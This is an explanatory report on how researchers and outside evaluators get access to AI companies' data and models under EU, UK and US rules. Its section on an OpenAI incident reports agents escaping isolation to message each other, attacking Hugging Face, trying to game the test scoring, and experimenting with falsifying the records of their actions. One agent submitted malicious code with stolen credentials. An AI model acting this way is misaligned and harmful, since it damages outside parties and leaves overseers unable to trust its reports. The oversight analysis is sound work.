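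In an earlier test, Halil and colleagues sent requests to the coordinators of all 27 EU countries between March and June 2024 and obtained no meaningful data. One authority rejected requests that weren't in its national language. The delegated act didn't exist yet, so the test is weak evidence of how coordinators assess applications now. But the Dutch team's rejection shows that language can still be a problem.

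Applicants also have to guess what data a company holds. The delegated act requires companies to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. She noted that researchers know much less about search engines' internal data than about social networks' data. This will make the first requests about ChatGPT harder to write.

### Fines and lawsuits over refused access

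The Commission can fine companies that don't give researchers access. Its first fine under the DSA was €120 million, against X. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On and What to Expect* lists X's failure to provide public data as one of three breaches, along with its misleading blue checkmarks and inadequate advertising repository. The fine came more than a year after the Commission announced its preliminary findings in July 2024.

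The online shop AliExpress avoided a similar decision by making binding commitments in June 2025, including some on researchers' access. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had also failed to give adequate access to public data. Researchers can also go to court. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International public data about the German election, and X challenged the order.

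These cases all concern public data. A company can't break its duty to provide non-public data until a coordinator sends it a reasoned request, so nobody yet knows how strictly the Commission will enforce that duty. Companies may also pressure researchers. Pierri and colleagues say that in meetings, some platforms alluded to possible legal action against researchers and nonprofits.

### Britain's unused power

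Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government require online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. Researchers can't apply for data under the Act until the government makes detailed regulations, which it doesn't appear to have done by September 2026. That month Boutopoulou, lead author of a report for a publicly funded taskforce, was still arguing for better access in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026). Boutopoulou notes that access has become harder since X ended its free research service in 2023 and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

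British researchers can apply for data under the DSA because applicants don't have to be based in the EU, but their research must concern risks within the EU. A British university could therefore request data on how ChatGPT answers French voters, but not on how it answers British ones.

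## What access do AI laws and company programmes give outside evaluators?

The Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for a company's internal data and requires a regulator to respond. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's main AI safety law, SB 53, gives researchers a similar procedure for AI models. Evaluators who get internal access to an AI developer do so because a regulator appointed them or the developer invited them.

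The difference matters most when evaluators and companies disagree. If a company refuses to hand over data, vetted researchers can rely on a regulator's order. Regulator-appointed experts can rely on the regulator's power to fine the company, but they work on its questions rather than their own. Invited evaluators can only ask, and a developer that dislikes their questions can decline to answer or stop inviting them.

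### The European Commission's powers

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose AI models must keep, plus any other information it needs to check whether they comply with the Act. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate the model itself, either to check compliance when the documents aren't enough or to investigate systemic risks, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons. It can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, and for source code. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but its wording is broad enough to cover inspecting them.

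A company that refuses access or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The Commission may appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It may draw some of them from the scientific panel, specialists who advise it on general-purpose models and can warn it about dangerous ones. The experts must be independent of every AI developer, so a firm that depends on developers' fees would have trouble qualifying.

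Article 78 requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets and source code. It makes an exception where the Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosure, for instance to expose misconduct in the public interest. An appointed expert who relied on this exception would be taking a big risk. The Act also doesn't require the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings.

Suppose a university team finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about pathogens and wants to know whether the model or its filters are at fault. The team can send its findings to the AI Office or the scientific panel and hope that one of them acts. If the Commission opens an evaluation, it can appoint the team or someone else, or do the evaluation itself. Companies that build products on a model have a right to lodge a complaint against its developer, but researchers do not.

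### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, but not to bring in outsiders. Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk before its release, and must give them adequate access, information and time. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, use secure systems and be willing to keep commercial secrets.

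The Code exempts signatories from using outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that counts as safe under the Code. The second is when the signatory looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

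The first exemption makes sense for minor updates, although the developer itself makes the comparison. The second depends on what counts as qualified. A developer with demanding security requirements could rule out most university groups and then truthfully report that it had found no qualified evaluator.

Signatories also have duties after release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary. They must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of the model, including those with minimal safeguards, unless an exemption for similarly safe models applies. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They may not train on the evaluators' questions and results without consent, which keeps the same tests usable on the next model.

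The Code also bars legal or technical retaliation against evaluators who test in good faith, a protection much like the safe harbours Longpre and colleagues proposed. In return, evaluators must handle sensitive data responsibly and follow the developer's disclosure rules. Those rules must let them publish within 30 business days, unless a serious risk justifies a longer delay.

This is the closest AI law comes to giving researchers a claim of their own, since a team can apply under published criteria. But signatories owe these duties to the Commission, not to applicants, and a rejected team has no obvious way to challenge the decision. The Code also doesn't specify how many evaluators are sufficient. The developer's full report on a model, including the outside evaluations, goes to the AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing it helps reduce risks.

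The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 full signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it accepted the rules on evaluators but not those on copyright and transparency. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't on the list. These three companies still have to comply with the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they can try to demonstrate compliance without outside evaluators.

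### American commitments and duties

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to hire auditors before those standards exist. The commitment to hire auditors gives no access to academics whom none of the six companies hire.

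The government's own testing is hard for outsiders to assess. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents about its voluntary testing framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and had reached an agreement with the administration in September.

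California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but it doesn't require them to use any. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but Goyal and colleagues point out that the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The reports are exempt from California's public records law.

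The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create licensed "independent verification organisations" to check the most advanced AI developers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by pointing out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But public companies do choose and pay their auditors, which makes the comparison less reassuring. Investors can rely on financial audits partly because auditors need a licence, follow common standards and can lose that licence for bad work, and no comparable system exists yet for AI evaluators.

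### Three investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must break into a program through one specified flaw. The models ran as agents, able to take actions on a computer by themselves. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

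METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test calculated their scores so that they could cheat. According to Goyal and colleagues, the attack didn't trigger SB 53's reporting duty.

METR is a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities in AI models. On 29 July it agreed with OpenAI on the terms of an outside investigation, and two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI's offices for two days. They had seven questions to answer:

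- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid what they were doing
- whether they worked together
- whether ExploitGym contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI had asked for the last question. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free API credits.

The investigators could read transcripts of what the agents did, including the models' raw reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They had to request data because they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the investigators from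 running new tests on the model.

For the first visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A selection like this can miss behaviour the company didn't think to look for. The investigators noted the gaps in their draft reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for agents that had used the message board.

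To check whether this set was complete, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, about 3% of the activity could still have been missing, because a sample of 100 would miss a gap that size about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

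Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the attacking agents, to do most of the reading. METR found that Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to them. If they had been free to take the transcripts elsewhere, they could have had another company's model repeat the analysis.

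METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the report. Trade secret law would give OpenAI less power, because it protects only information with commercial value, which an embarrassing fact may not have. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR states that, apart from the redactions it points out in the text, the report omits nothing important to its conclusions.

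OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their task did not include checking its claims. The table compares what the two reports cover.

| Subject | Outside investigators | OpenAI's technical report |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents did to Hugging Face | Covered | Covered |
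| Agents' unexpected communication in May | Outside the scope | Covered |
| The agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems | Outside the scope | Covered |
| How OpenAI detected the incident and responded | Outside the scope | Covered |
| OpenAI's plan to prevent a repeat | Outside the scope | Covered |
| Whether the models would do something worse | Outside the scope | Not a listed topic |

For most of these subjects, the public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's account. Where the two reports overlap, they differ in emphasis. In its introduction, OpenAI calls the models' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluations. The investigators describe hundreds of agents organising projects to trick the scoring system and experimenting with ways to falsify the records of their actions.

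METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An agency that can investigate a plane crash without the airline's invitation has much less reason to worry about losing access.

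The European Commission might have had trouble investigating too. The AI Act excludes research and testing of models before they go on the market, and OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers an internal research model. The Commission would have a stronger case for examining GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

### Depth of access against independence

Brundage and colleagues argue that public disclosure can't replace audits, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want auditors to have deep but secure access to non-public information. To make audits comparable, they propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A six-day audit at OpenAI would rank near the lower end. An audit at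 the highest level would have to detect missing transcripts even if OpenAI had wanted to hide them.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, could get closer to this. They can see unreleased models and internal documents, and they can ask an engineer what a puzzling result means. But a developer will let in only a few people and will want control over them. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators who have a lot of access with a much larger number of outside auditors who have less access but more independence. Outside auditors may lose little when they test for bias, because that depends more on querying a model than on seeing its internals.

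*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for this work, and acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that evaluation shouldn't work this way.

Developers worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) describes two precautions under discussion: having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry is reasonable, since an evaluator who knows two companies' training methods could accidentally reveal one company's methods to the other.

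An engineer may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is listening. A ban on evaluators working for two companies would also make it harder to compare companies, especially if it covered whole organisations instead of individual staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month in early 2026, which an organisation-wide ban would have prevented.

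Most researchers will never be embedded at an AI company, and the programmes open to them offer much less. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered free API credits to researchers who apply. In 2025, OpenAI's programme gave up to $1,000 per project, while the three investigators at OpenAI used about 400 times that amount. The credits save researchers money but provide roughly the same black-box access that any customer can buy.

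### Who gets chosen and what they may publish

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan's account of the Reuters story, the companies sought this control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

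Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can mention the cuts if they are large.

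The right to mention cuts matters because it helps readers allow for missing results. Suppose outsiders carry out 20 evaluations and four find serious problems, but developers quietly block two of those four reports. The public sees 18 reports, two of which (11%) describe serious problems, although the true share is 20%. If evaluators can reveal that two reports exist but aren't public, readers can work out that the true share is between 10% and 20%.

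METR held this right when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded by publishing a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

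Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it. This is a weakness here because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers can't examine it and offer their own.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

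Developers can also influence the findings by choosing the evaluator. Even among honest evaluators, a developer that prefers cooperative ones will tend to get those who give it the benefit of the doubt, and evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to cooperate. Letting the government choose would create a different problem, because evaluators' beliefs have become a political issue. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI.

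An evaluator can avoid these problems by testing models whose weights are public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a dozen past partnerships with developers, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and three evaluations that METR did without any company involvement. Those three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, which anyone can download.
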